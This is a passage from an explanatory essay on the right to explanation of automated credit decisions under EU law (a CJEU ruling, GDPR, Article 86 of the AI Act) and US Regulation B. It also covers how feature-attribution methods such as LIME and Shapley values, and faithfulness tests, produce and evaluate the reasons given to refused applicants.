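Paragraph 62 contains the most practical suggestion. In a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The imaginary lender could write that the applicant would have got the loan with no missed payment, or with an income of €45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this type in 2018. But the Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such a statement would be enough, and didn't say which changes a company has to mention.

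Paragraph 61 makes up for part of that last omission, so the two paragraphs work much better together than either would alone. The omission might otherwise let the lender that deducts 3 points for living in a certain district talk only about income. But if the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used, the lender has to tell her that it used her address. She can then ask what would have happened at a different address.

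The Court also dealt with CK's contradictory results. If the company had made a separate profile for the phone operator and kept it from her, she could demand it under her ordinary right to see her personal data. She could use the same right to check whether the facts on file were correct. If the profile differed from the score she had received, the company also had to explain the difference (paragraphs 63 to 65).

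The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must be detailed enough for the person to verify it. The Court of Justice didn't include this requirement in its answer, so CK is entitled to a true explanation but may not be entitled to the evidence needed to verify it.

Under paragraphs 74 to 76, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case. The expert's list of scores contains other people's data, so it would presumably go through this procedure too.

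This arrangement suits the problem fairly well. A judge with an expert's help can test a model much more thoroughly than CK could, and the company can no longer decide for itself what counts as secret. It is also slow. The dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, but more than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

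### How legal experts judge sample explanations

The ruling leaves national courts to judge whether a particular explanation is good enough. State and colleagues provide some evidence of what lawyers might think of the explanations that existing software produces. They contacted around thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews.

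The questionnaire asked them to imagine that they were legal consultants to a bank. The bank used a random forest (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) to predict whether a customer was a high risk. State and colleagues had trained the model on German credit data, and its predictions were right in 81.5% of test cases. Every expert saw a chart showing how much each feature mattered to the model overall. They also saw two of three kinds of local explanation:

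- a chart of attributions for the refused customer
- a table of similar applications that the model would have approved
- a pair of rules, one describing why the model refused the customer and the other what would have led to approval

The overall chart did worst. The experts found it hard to understand and of little use to someone who wanted to contest a refusal, and one wanted a "reference [to the customer] case rather than a global description". They preferred the local explanations, though one lawyer called the attribution chart "too difficult for me". Opinions of the rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible", but only four people had seen them.

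The table of approved applications comes closest to what the Court suggests in paragraph 62. A small majority of the experts who saw it thought it would help a customer contest the decision, but they considered it inadequate for checking that the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that it "seems great to make a customer happy" because it shows her how to improve her chances, but couldn't see how it would help her assess the risk of discrimination.

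The GDPR gives people access to their data so that they can contest decisions and check that companies process the data lawfully. An explanation that helps with the first may do little to help with the second. For example, a customer who learns that a higher income would have got her the loan can correct a wrong income on her file, but she still won't know whether the bank treats women worse than men with the same income.

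State and colleagues also varied whether the refused customer was really a high risk or the model had made a mistake. This made no noticeable difference to the experts' answers. That seems right for a legal standard, because people usually ask for an explanation before anyone knows whether the decision was wrong.

In the interviews, the experts generally wanted plain text alongside the charts. Two argued strongly that the bank should justify its decision as well as describe how the model had reached it. Selbst and Barocas also think most complaints are about justification. Another expert doubted that explanations were the main issue and cared more about an efficient complaints procedure.

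State and colleagues couldn't conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR. Their study had few participants and used an imaginary bank, so it can't show what courts will decide. Some of the criticism was about the charts' design, which a bank could improve. But the participants knew this area of law well and still had trouble with the explanations, so an ordinary customer would probably have more trouble.

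### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave a large gap because they generally don't cover decisions that are only partly automated. If a bank employee considers a score along with the rest of the file and then refuses the loan, the applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 15, unless the employee relied so heavily on the score that the SCHUFA ruling applies.

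Article 86 of the AI Act, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is meant for such cases. It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, whether or not a human is involved. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

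She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The imaginary lender would have to say, for example, that its software calculated a score of 7, that an employee reviewed the file, and that the missed payment mattered most. This wording does not require a counterfactual or a description of the model.

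It is unsettled how much detail the "main elements" must include. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that people must learn enough to challenge the decision effectively. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded*, also reads Article 86 as giving people a basis for exercising their rights, and lists some exceptions, including systems that act as safety components in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. The article doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR will usually take precedence for fully automated decisions.

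### When Article 86 takes effect

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The amendments did not change the date from which Article 86 applies. Their text, which the Future of Life Institute has put online, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows that provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore already applies, at least formally.

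Article 86 of the AI Act probably doesn't help anyone yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. One could reply that Annex III already exists and anyone can check whether it lists credit scoring.

The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless the systems' design changes significantly from then on. This covers every system in use today, so on a literal reading no bank owes anyone an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. A bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged might not owe one after that either. Public authorities get no such permanent exemption, but they have until August 2030 to comply.

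A court could read the exemption more narrowly. The preamble discusses it mainly as relief for companies that sell AI systems and would otherwise need new certification. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also describes it as an exemption from the postponed requirements, which don't include Article 86. The narrower reading fits better with a right that protects individuals, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 111, which refers to the whole Act.

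These amendments don't change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The law amends the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, and it restates that the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from special provisions such as the one on using sensitive data to detect bias. In a separate bill from November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The proposal kept the rights to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome.

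### Principal reasons in US credit law

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require American lenders to explain every refusal of credit, whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. The lender can send its reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

Regulation B requires the adverse action notice to be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender may not simply refer to its internal policies or state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The imaginary lender therefore couldn't write "you scored 7 and needed 10", even though this is true and tells the applicant how close she came.

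The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to the decision. The commentary gives the example of a refusal based on the age of the applicant's car.

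The duty is otherwise quite light. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. For the imaginary applicant, "missed payments" and "income" could be enough. She wouldn't learn how much each mattered or what income would have got her the loan. A European company, by contrast, might satisfy the Court of Justice by saying what change in the applicant's circumstances, such as a higher income, would have led to a different decision, without ranking its reasons.

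The commentary also lets lenders choose between methods of picking the principal reasons from a score. One method compares the applicant with people who barely passed, and another compares her with all applicants. Since the principal reasons for a refusal depend on the comparison, two lenders could give different reasons for the same score and both comply.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explained how these rules apply to complex algorithms in two circulars. The 2022 circular stated that lenders can't use a lack of understanding of their own models as an excuse. It also warned that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The 2023 circular stated that a lender may not tick the closest item on the checklist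 of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason to give.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Because the circulars only interpreted existing rules, a lender must still give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it scored, and neither the Act nor Regulation B contains an exception for models that are hard to explain. But the withdrawal removed the CFPB's guidance that an unvalidated approximation is not enough, which was the part most relevant to learned models.

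A more far-reaching change followed in April 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B itself. According to the law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

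The CFPB's summary lists the same three subjects and does not mention adverse action notices. The duty to give reasons is in a different section of Regulation B and also in the Act, which only Congress can change. Creditors must therefore still give refused applicants the principal reasons.

However, they can do less with them. Before the change, if a lender refused a thousand recent immigrants because of their short credit histories, a lawyer could use statistics to argue that the policy discriminated by national origin, and the lender would have to justify it. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB has given up this kind of statistical analysis under the Act. A lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core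 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Unless it succeeds, people who suspect discrimination by a lender will have to rely more on the reasons in their individual letters, which don't reveal this kind of pattern.

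## Local explanation: finding the factors that mattered in one case

A lender must identify the principal reasons for a refusal before it can tell the applicant what they were. Doshi-Velez and colleagues wanted explanations to list the main factors, ideally in order of significance, but a learned model outputs only a score. The usual way to find the factors is to vary the facts of the one case and see how the score changes. If changing a feature moves the score a lot, that feature mattered in this case, even if it matters little for other people.

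Deciding what to change each feature to is difficult because the main reason for a refusal depends on whom we compare the applicant with. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research which found that people explain an event by answering "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that didn't happen. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her usually doesn't specify Q, but any method that ranks the factors has to use one.

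### Approximating the model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of a single case. The software makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of a few features, by making this total as small as possible:

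sum over all copies of: closeness to the original case × (model's output − simple formula's output)²

The closeness term makes errors on similar cases count for more than errors on distant ones. The weights in the fitted formula then serve as the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was right about 94% of the test messages, which gave no hint of a problem. But LIME showed that it had classified one message largely by words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

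*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, acknowledges that there may be no simple formula that fits if the model behaves erratically even close to the case, and it suggests reporting how good the fit is. It describes LIME as fairly robust to the random choice of altered copies of the case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead treats that choice as a source of uncertainty, since a different set of copies can produce different weights.

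LIME has a more basic problem with refusals. If we fitted a weighted sum directly to the imaginary lender's three features, we would get the lender's formula back, including the 3-point deduction for each missed payment. The weight would be −3 even for an applicant who had never missed a payment and so had lost no points for it. The weights describe how the score would respond to a change, but a refused applicant wants to know where she lost points, and to work that out we have to compare her with someone else.

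### Dividing the gap between two applicants

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the gains from a joint project among the people who took part. The same method can divide the difference between two scores among the features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the simplest version Baseline Shapley. It compares the applicant with a single reference profile:

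1. Start with the reference profile and compute its score.
2. Put the features in some order. Switch them one at a time from the reference value to the applicant's value, and note how much the score changes at each switch.
3. Do the same for every other possible order.
4. Average the changes noted for each feature. This average is the feature's attribution.

In symbols, let n be the number of features and S any group of them that leaves out feature i. Let v(S) be the score of a mixed profile that has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. The attribution of feature i is

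φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every such group S, and |S| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i switches after the features in S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features there are six orders. Feature i comes first in a third of them, last in a third, and second in the remaining third, half the time after each of the other two features.

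Suppose we compare the imaginary applicant with someone who earns €50,000, has 6 years of credit history and has missed no payments. This reference profile scores 10 + 6 = 16 points, 9 more than her 7. Changing the income from €50,000 to €30,000 lowers the score by 4 points, the shorter history lowers it by 2, and the missed payment lowers it by 3. The order of these changes makes no difference because the lender's formula only adds and subtracts, so each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the two people on that feature.

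The division changes if we compare her with an applicant who barely passed. That applicant has an income of €40,000, 5 years of history and 1 missed payment, and scores 8 + 5 − 3 = 10.

| Feature | Applicant | Favourable profile | Points lost | Borderline profile | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €50,000 | 4 | €40,000 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit history | 4 years | 6 years | 2 | 5 years | 1 |
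| Score | 7 | 16 | 9 | 10 | 3 |

Her missed payment is no longer listed as a reason because the borderline applicant also missed one. Her file and the formula haven't changed, and the missed payment still takes 3 points off her score, exactly the number she needed for approval.

The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose the lender deducts twice as much, 6 points, for a missed payment when the credit history is shorter than five years. The applicant now scores 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, which is 12 points below the favourable profile. Income still accounts for 4 of those points. Switching her history first lowers the score by 2 points, and switching the missed payment then lowers it by 6. Switching the missed payment first lowers the score by only 3, because the profile still has 6 years of history, and switching the history then lowers it by 5. The averages are 3.5 for history and 4.5 for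 the missed payment, so the two features share equally the extra 3 points that are deducted only when they occur together.

This calculation needs the score of every mixed profile: 8 scores for three features and about a million for twenty. With many more features, the software has to sample some of the orders at random. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) criticize existing methods for not reporting how uncertain the sampled results were, and they show how to add confidence intervals.

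### One theorem and several methods

Shapley attribution is appealing partly because a mathematical result seems to rule out any alternative. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) listed three properties that attributions should have: they should add up to the output they explain, a missing feature should get nothing, and a feature's attribution should not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley's has all three. Their version, SHAP, became very popular.

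The theorem requires a score for every group of features, but it doesn't specify how to calculate that score when some features are absent. Baseline Shapley replaces the absent features with values from a reference profile. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee defined it, uses the model's average output for people who share the values of the features that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the various versions "give very different results, rendering the uniqueness result meaningless."

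Merrick and Taly illustrate the problem with a removal company whose model recommends every man and no women. Of the applicants, 90% are men, and everyone who is good at lifting is a man. For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1, compared with an average of 0.9. SHAP divides the difference of 0.1 equally between his sex and his lifting ability, although the model ignores lifting. It gives lifting credit because an applicant who lifts well must be a man, and the model recommends every man. A version that draws the missing features from all applicants, regardless of his other features, correctly attributes all 0.1 to his sex.

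SHAP would seriously mislead a court looking into discrimination, because it makes a purely sexist rule look half reasonable. The other approach also has a weakness: mixing two people's features can produce a person who couldn't exist. For example, credit utilisation is the balance on a person's cards divided by their limit, so switching the balance without the utilisation makes the file inconsistent. A model's score for such a file may mean very little. The common solution is to switch closely related features together, as a single factor.

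### Choosing the reference profile

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) turned Baseline Shapley into a procedure for writing adverse action notices. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. The lender picks a reference profile that its model would approve, divides the gap in predicted default risk between this profile and the refused applicant among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. The gap is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. A gap of 1 means that the applicant's odds of default are about 2.7 times those of the reference profile.

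A demonstration of the procedure used simulated credit card data with ten features. The model refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. The reference profile had a probability of 1.6%, and one refused applicant had 29.4%. The length of her credit history accounted for 59.5% of the gap, and her number of recent credit inquiries (checks of her file after she applied for credit) accounted for 31.2%, so these would be the principal reasons for her refusal.

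A second applicant, with a predicted probability of 85.8%, shows why grouping related features matters. Three of the ten features measured late payment in slightly different ways, and their shares were 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6%. A notice giving two reasons would have named late payment twice and left out her credit history, whose share was 26.5%. When Nair and colleagues treated the three features as one factor, late payment accounted for 75.7% of the gap and credit history came second.

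Their method works with any reference profile, and they discuss several. They say it is common to use values at or near the best possible, but they consider medians or other percentiles more reasonable. A lender could also use the nearest profile that would get approval, which shows the applicant the least she would have to change, or the nearest such profile that differs only in features she can control. Either profile would vary between applicants, which Nair and colleagues think may be hard to explain to customers.

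Agus Sudjianto, a member of the Wells Fargo group, later helped measure how much the choice of comparison group matters. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had barely passed. Switching from 50 chosen at random to the 50 the model treated as most similar to the applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Because the data were simulated, they could also replace the trained model with the true formula for default risk. With the same 50 people for comparison, this changed the leading reason for only about 7%. In this simulation, at least, a lender's choice of comparison group mattered much more than the errors in its model.

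One applicant in the simulation had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen group also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had ever paid late. Compared with that group, her late payments contributed 1.87 to the gap in log-odds, and her card use slightly helped her. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, and they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them, her card use contributed 1.14 and her late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the explanation changed especially strongly between the two groups. They treat the choice of group as a policy matter for the lender.

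Comparing a refused applicant with someone who barely passed can help explain why she fell short, but the explanation depends on who is chosen, because people can barely pass in very different ways. Someone with the imaginary applicant's income and credit history but no missed payments would also score exactly 10. Compared with that person, she lost all 3 points through the missed payment and none through income or history, the reverse of the result from the other borderline profile. Averaging over everyone near the threshold avoids relying on one arbitrary person, but the reasons then depend on who happens to apply to this lender.

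### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

If different reference profiles produce different explanations, a test that picks out the most faithful one would help. Researchers have proposed many such tests, and Shanklin and colleagues compare three established ones in detail. In the formulas below, s(x) is the score in favour of the output being explained, such as a refusal. R is the set of features that the explanation lists as important, I is a change to the input, and φ·I is the change in the score that the attributions predict for I.

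| Test | Formula | Better result | Reading of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² | Low | The numbers predict how the score will change |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(x with only R kept) | Low | The named features are enough for this output |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x with R removed) | High | The output depends on the named features |

For the imaginary lender's original formula, the same explanation does best on all three tests. Let s be the number of points by which the applicant falls short of the favourable profile. It starts at 9, and removing a feature means giving it that profile's value. The attributions 4, 3 and 2 predict the effect of each switch exactly, so infidelity is 0. The top two features are income and the missed payment. Keeping only those two leaves a shortfall of 7, so sufficiency is 9 − 7 = 2. Removing them leaves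 a shortfall of 2, so comprehensiveness is 9 − 2 = 7. No other pair does better on either test.

When features interact, this agreement can disappear. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features that gives the case a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then tested three explanations, each naming its two highest-ranked features.

| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
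|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one of the three tests. The one with a perfect infidelity score does worst on the other two, because features 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 without features 3 and 4. Feature 1 matters a great deal, but only in combination with other features.

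Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three tests measures badly. An explanation is faithful, they say, if it makes an accurate claim about the model, and a bare list of features doesn't make a definite claim. "Income and missed payments" could mean that the refusal depended on these two factors or that they were enough for it. A test therefore has to specify what the explanation claims, which comparisons count as evidence and how to combine their results. Infidelity, for instance, treats the attributions as predictions, compares the case with altered versions of it and averages the squared errors. Shanklin and colleagues fitted eight established tests into this scheme and found that these choices explained the differences between them.

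A test that removes features has to put other values in their place, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference profile. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examined two popular tests that remove or restore features in order of importance, and found that the ranking of attribution methods was highly sensitive to the replacement values. A lender therefore can't avoid an arbitrary choice of reference by running such a test, because choosing the replacement values is the same choice in a less visible form.

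Other tests compare the applicant with real people instead of altered copies. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) also uses the word "sufficiency", but to mean the share of cases fitting an explanation that get the same decision. If the lender gives "one missed payment" as its reason, this test measures the share of applicants with one missed payment whom the lender refuses. That share would be lower in a rich town, where most of these applicants have enough points to be approved anyway, than in a poor one, even though the lender uses the same formula in both.

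Dasgupta and colleagues also measure consistency, the extent to which cases with the same explanation get the same decision. SHAP is perfectly consistent and LIME is not. This is weak evidence in SHAP's favour, because SHAP's consistency is guaranteed by its attributions adding up to the output minus a fixed number. A method that always attributed that entire difference to the applicant's income would be just as consistent.

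*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different tests and reporting where they disagree, because no single one is authoritative. This is sensible advice for researchers comparing methods, but a lender has to send one notice, and knowing that two tests favour different reasons doesn't settle which reason to print. Shanklin and colleagues would choose the test according to the explanation's purpose, which at least gives the lender a basis for arguing for one test over another.

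### Joint effects in the Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues applied their approach to the procedure of Nair and colleagues, which names the factors with the largest attributions. This amounts to picking the notice whose factors have the highest average attribution, and they showed that doing so is equivalent to a test of faithfulness. The test replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with reference values. A notice does well if her predicted risk tends to fall most when the group includes many of the factors the notice names. Shanklin and colleagues then asked whether this test could be justified by the form of an adverse action notice, its purposes and the rules about its content.

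Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the threshold, in the direction of the refused applicant, for three reasons. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, the official commentary on Regulation B mentions comparison with people at or just above the passing score, and a notice should show applicants where they fell short. The procedure allows such a profile, but the one in the demonstration had a 1.6% probability of default, far below the 25% threshold.

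Joint effects are harder to settle. In one example, a short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley attribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
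| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

Shapley's method splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Improving either omitted factor would help the applicant more than improving either of the two listed. If the credit bureau had recorded her utilisation wrongly, correcting it would remove the whole joint effect of 4, but she would not know from the notice to check it. This matters because Congress intended the notices partly to help people correct errors and improve their applications.

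The reason to split the joint effect is that the attributions then add up to the actual gap of 9.5. The figures in the right-hand column add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice. Ranking factors by those figures can also miss factors that mattered. Suppose a model adds 4 if an applicant has either a short history or high utilisation, and one applicant has both. Improving only one would change nothing, so both factors would get 0 and the notice might mention neither. Shapley's method would give each factor 2.

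The law doesn't specify whether a factor that matters only in combination with others is a principal reason, or how high it should rank. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to explain why dividing responsibility among factors should take priority over identifying the most useful corrections. They don't propose a ranking of their own.

A lender could reduce the conflict, though not settle it, by listing more reasons. The commentary on Regulation B allows up to four, which is enough to name every factor in this example. With more factors, the lender would still have to choose, but it could add any factor whose improvement alone would have made a large difference, even if its attribution ranks low. Finding those factors would take no extra calculation, because the software already scores the applicant with each factor alone set to the reference value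 when it computes the attributions exactly.

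## Counterfactual faithfulness: whether the explanation holds when the facts change

An applicant who knows the main reasons a lender refused her may still not know whether a higher income would have got her the loan. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want explanations to support that kind of conclusion, a property they call counterfactual faithfulness and define precisely enough to test. They argue that if a lender tells someone her income was the determining factor and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect an approval.

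### Testing a rule on similar cases

The readable rule that explains a decision about an applicant, x, should still match the system's decisions when x changes slightly. If eₓ is that rule, a checker can prepare a set of altered applications, C(x), and count the matches. If f(x′) is the system's decision on an altered application x′, the rate of faithfulness is

rate = (number of x′ in C(x) for which eₓ(x′) = f(x′)) ÷ (number of x′ in C(x))

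Suppose the imaginary lender's applicant earns €30,000 and has 4 years of credit history and 1 missed payment. The lender tells her that it refused her because her income is below €45,000. Stated as a rule, this explanation is "refuse below €45,000, otherwise approve". We can test the rule on four altered applications.

| Altered application | Score | Lender's decision | Rule's prediction | Match |
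|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income €45,000 | 9 + 4 − 3 = 10 | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| No missed payment | 6 + 4 − 0 = 10 | Approve | Refuse | No |
| Income €45,000, 3 years of history | 9 + 3 − 3 = 9 | Refuse | Approve | No |
| Income €40,000 | 8 + 4 − 3 = 9 | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |

The rule is right in two of the four cases. Both errors could harm someone who relied on the rule. If the missed payment on her file belongs to somebody else, she may not dispute it, because she thinks only her income counted. The other error would give false hope to a person with a slightly shorter credit history.

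The statement "with an income of €45,000 you would have got the loan" is still true, as the first row shows. It changes only the income and holds every other fact fixed. The rule fails because it also claims that income decides the outcome even when other facts change. If a lender writes only "income below €45,000", the applicant has to guess whether it means the statement or the rule.

### Choosing the cases

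The 50% depends on the four cases as well as on the rule, so anyone free to pick the cases can get almost any rate. If we had varied only income, the rule would have been right every time. If we had tested only the other two changes, a clean payment record and a seven-year credit history, it would have been wrong both times, because the lender approves both applications and the rule predicts refusals.

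Doshi-Velez and colleagues limit the test to small changes and related situations, but they don't define either term. The number of missed payments can't change by less than one, yet one missed payment affects the score as much as €15,000 of income. Whether that change counts as small depends on whether we measure it in the application or in the score.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which proposes a similar test for language models, also leaves the choice to the evaluator and acknowledges that the validity of the result depends on that choice. It criticises earlier tests for changing one fact at a time, because such tests can't show whether an explanation captures how facts interact. In the third row of the table, for example, the rule's error appears only when income and credit history both change. The proposed solution is to use real records that differ from the original in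 a few features.

Real records also have the advantage of describing possible people. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, altered records from a US census dataset by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the altered records were physically impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. When a person has neither gains nor losses, independent noise makes at least one of the two figures negative three times out of four. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help, but drawing similar real records from the dataset produced no impossible cases. However, the dataset may not contain the case an applicant cares about, such as someone exactly like her but with a clean payment record.

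How far the cases lie from the original also matters. In another experiment, Burger fitted simple formulas to a neural network's output around 50 points near its decision threshold. The average squared difference between the formula's probability and the network's was 0.054 across the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 very close to the original points. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so the overall average barely reflected the formulas' larger errors around the cases they were meant to explain.

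A company could also game the test by making the neighbourhood tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that an explanation covering only the applicant herself can be perfectly accurate but useless. They also warn against averaging error rates over everyone, because an average can't distinguish a method that fails badly for a few people from one that does a mediocre job for many. They would instead set a tolerable error rate and report the share of people whose explanations exceed it. This would suit a regulator who wants to know how many applicants got a bad explanation.

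Different explanations can match a model equally well. Burger fitted simple formulas to a model's predictions for 250 census records, then repeated this with a new random sample of neighbouring records. The formulas matched the model equally well both times, but the feature with the largest weight changed in 8% of cases. A lender that ranks its reasons by these weights could give some applicants a different main reason after a rerun, and no one could tell from the match rate which reason was better.

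The test cases should probably depend on what the applicant wants to do. If she suspects an error in her file, they need to cover a correction to each recorded fact, including facts the lender didn't mention. If she wants to apply again, they need to cover changes she could bring about. Either way, someone other than the lender should choose the cases before seeing the explanation.

### Consistency and sufficiency

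Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference between consistency and sufficiency with a program that identifies landscapes in photographs and explains the label "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label. Sufficiency also counts photographs that contain a zebra but that the program explains in another way, such as by pointing to a baobab tree. In symbols, where e(x) is the explanation for case x and x′ is another case drawn from the population:

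consistency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

sufficiency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) also applies to x′ ]

Averaging either one over the population gives a figure for the whole system.

Consistency would be a poor test of refusal letters. Lenders usually explain only their refusals, so everyone who receives the reason "income below €45,000" was refused, and consistency would be perfect even if the lender chose its reasons at random. Sufficiency is a stricter test because it also counts people who earn less than €45,000 and got the loan.

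But an explanation can have perfect sufficiency and still mislead the applicant about what would change the decision. Suppose the lender says it refused her because she earns no more than €30,000, has no more than 4 years of credit history and has missed at least one payment. Nobody who fits this description can score more than 7 points, so the lender refuses them all and sufficiency is 100%. If she takes the explanation to mean that anyone outside the description is approved, she will wrongly expect approval with an income of €40,000 and will be right about only two of the four altered applications. Counterfactual faithfulness reveals this error because it also tests what happens when the stated facts no longer hold, while sufficiency tests only whether they lead to a refusal.

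In practice, a checker also learns nothing from an explanation that applies to only one person. Dasgupta and colleagues compared four ways of highlighting the words that led a model to label a film review as positive or negative. One method, Anchors, looks for a condition under which the model nearly always gives the same answer.

| Words highlighted | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency | Share of explanations that were unique |
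|---|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All the words | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first three rank as expected. Highlighting the whole review is perfectly consistent and sufficient, because an identical review would get an identical label. Its estimate was still zero, because no two reviews were identical and there was nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that no better estimator could solve this problem. When every explanation is different, one cannot tell from any finite sample whether a method is perfect or no better than a coin toss.

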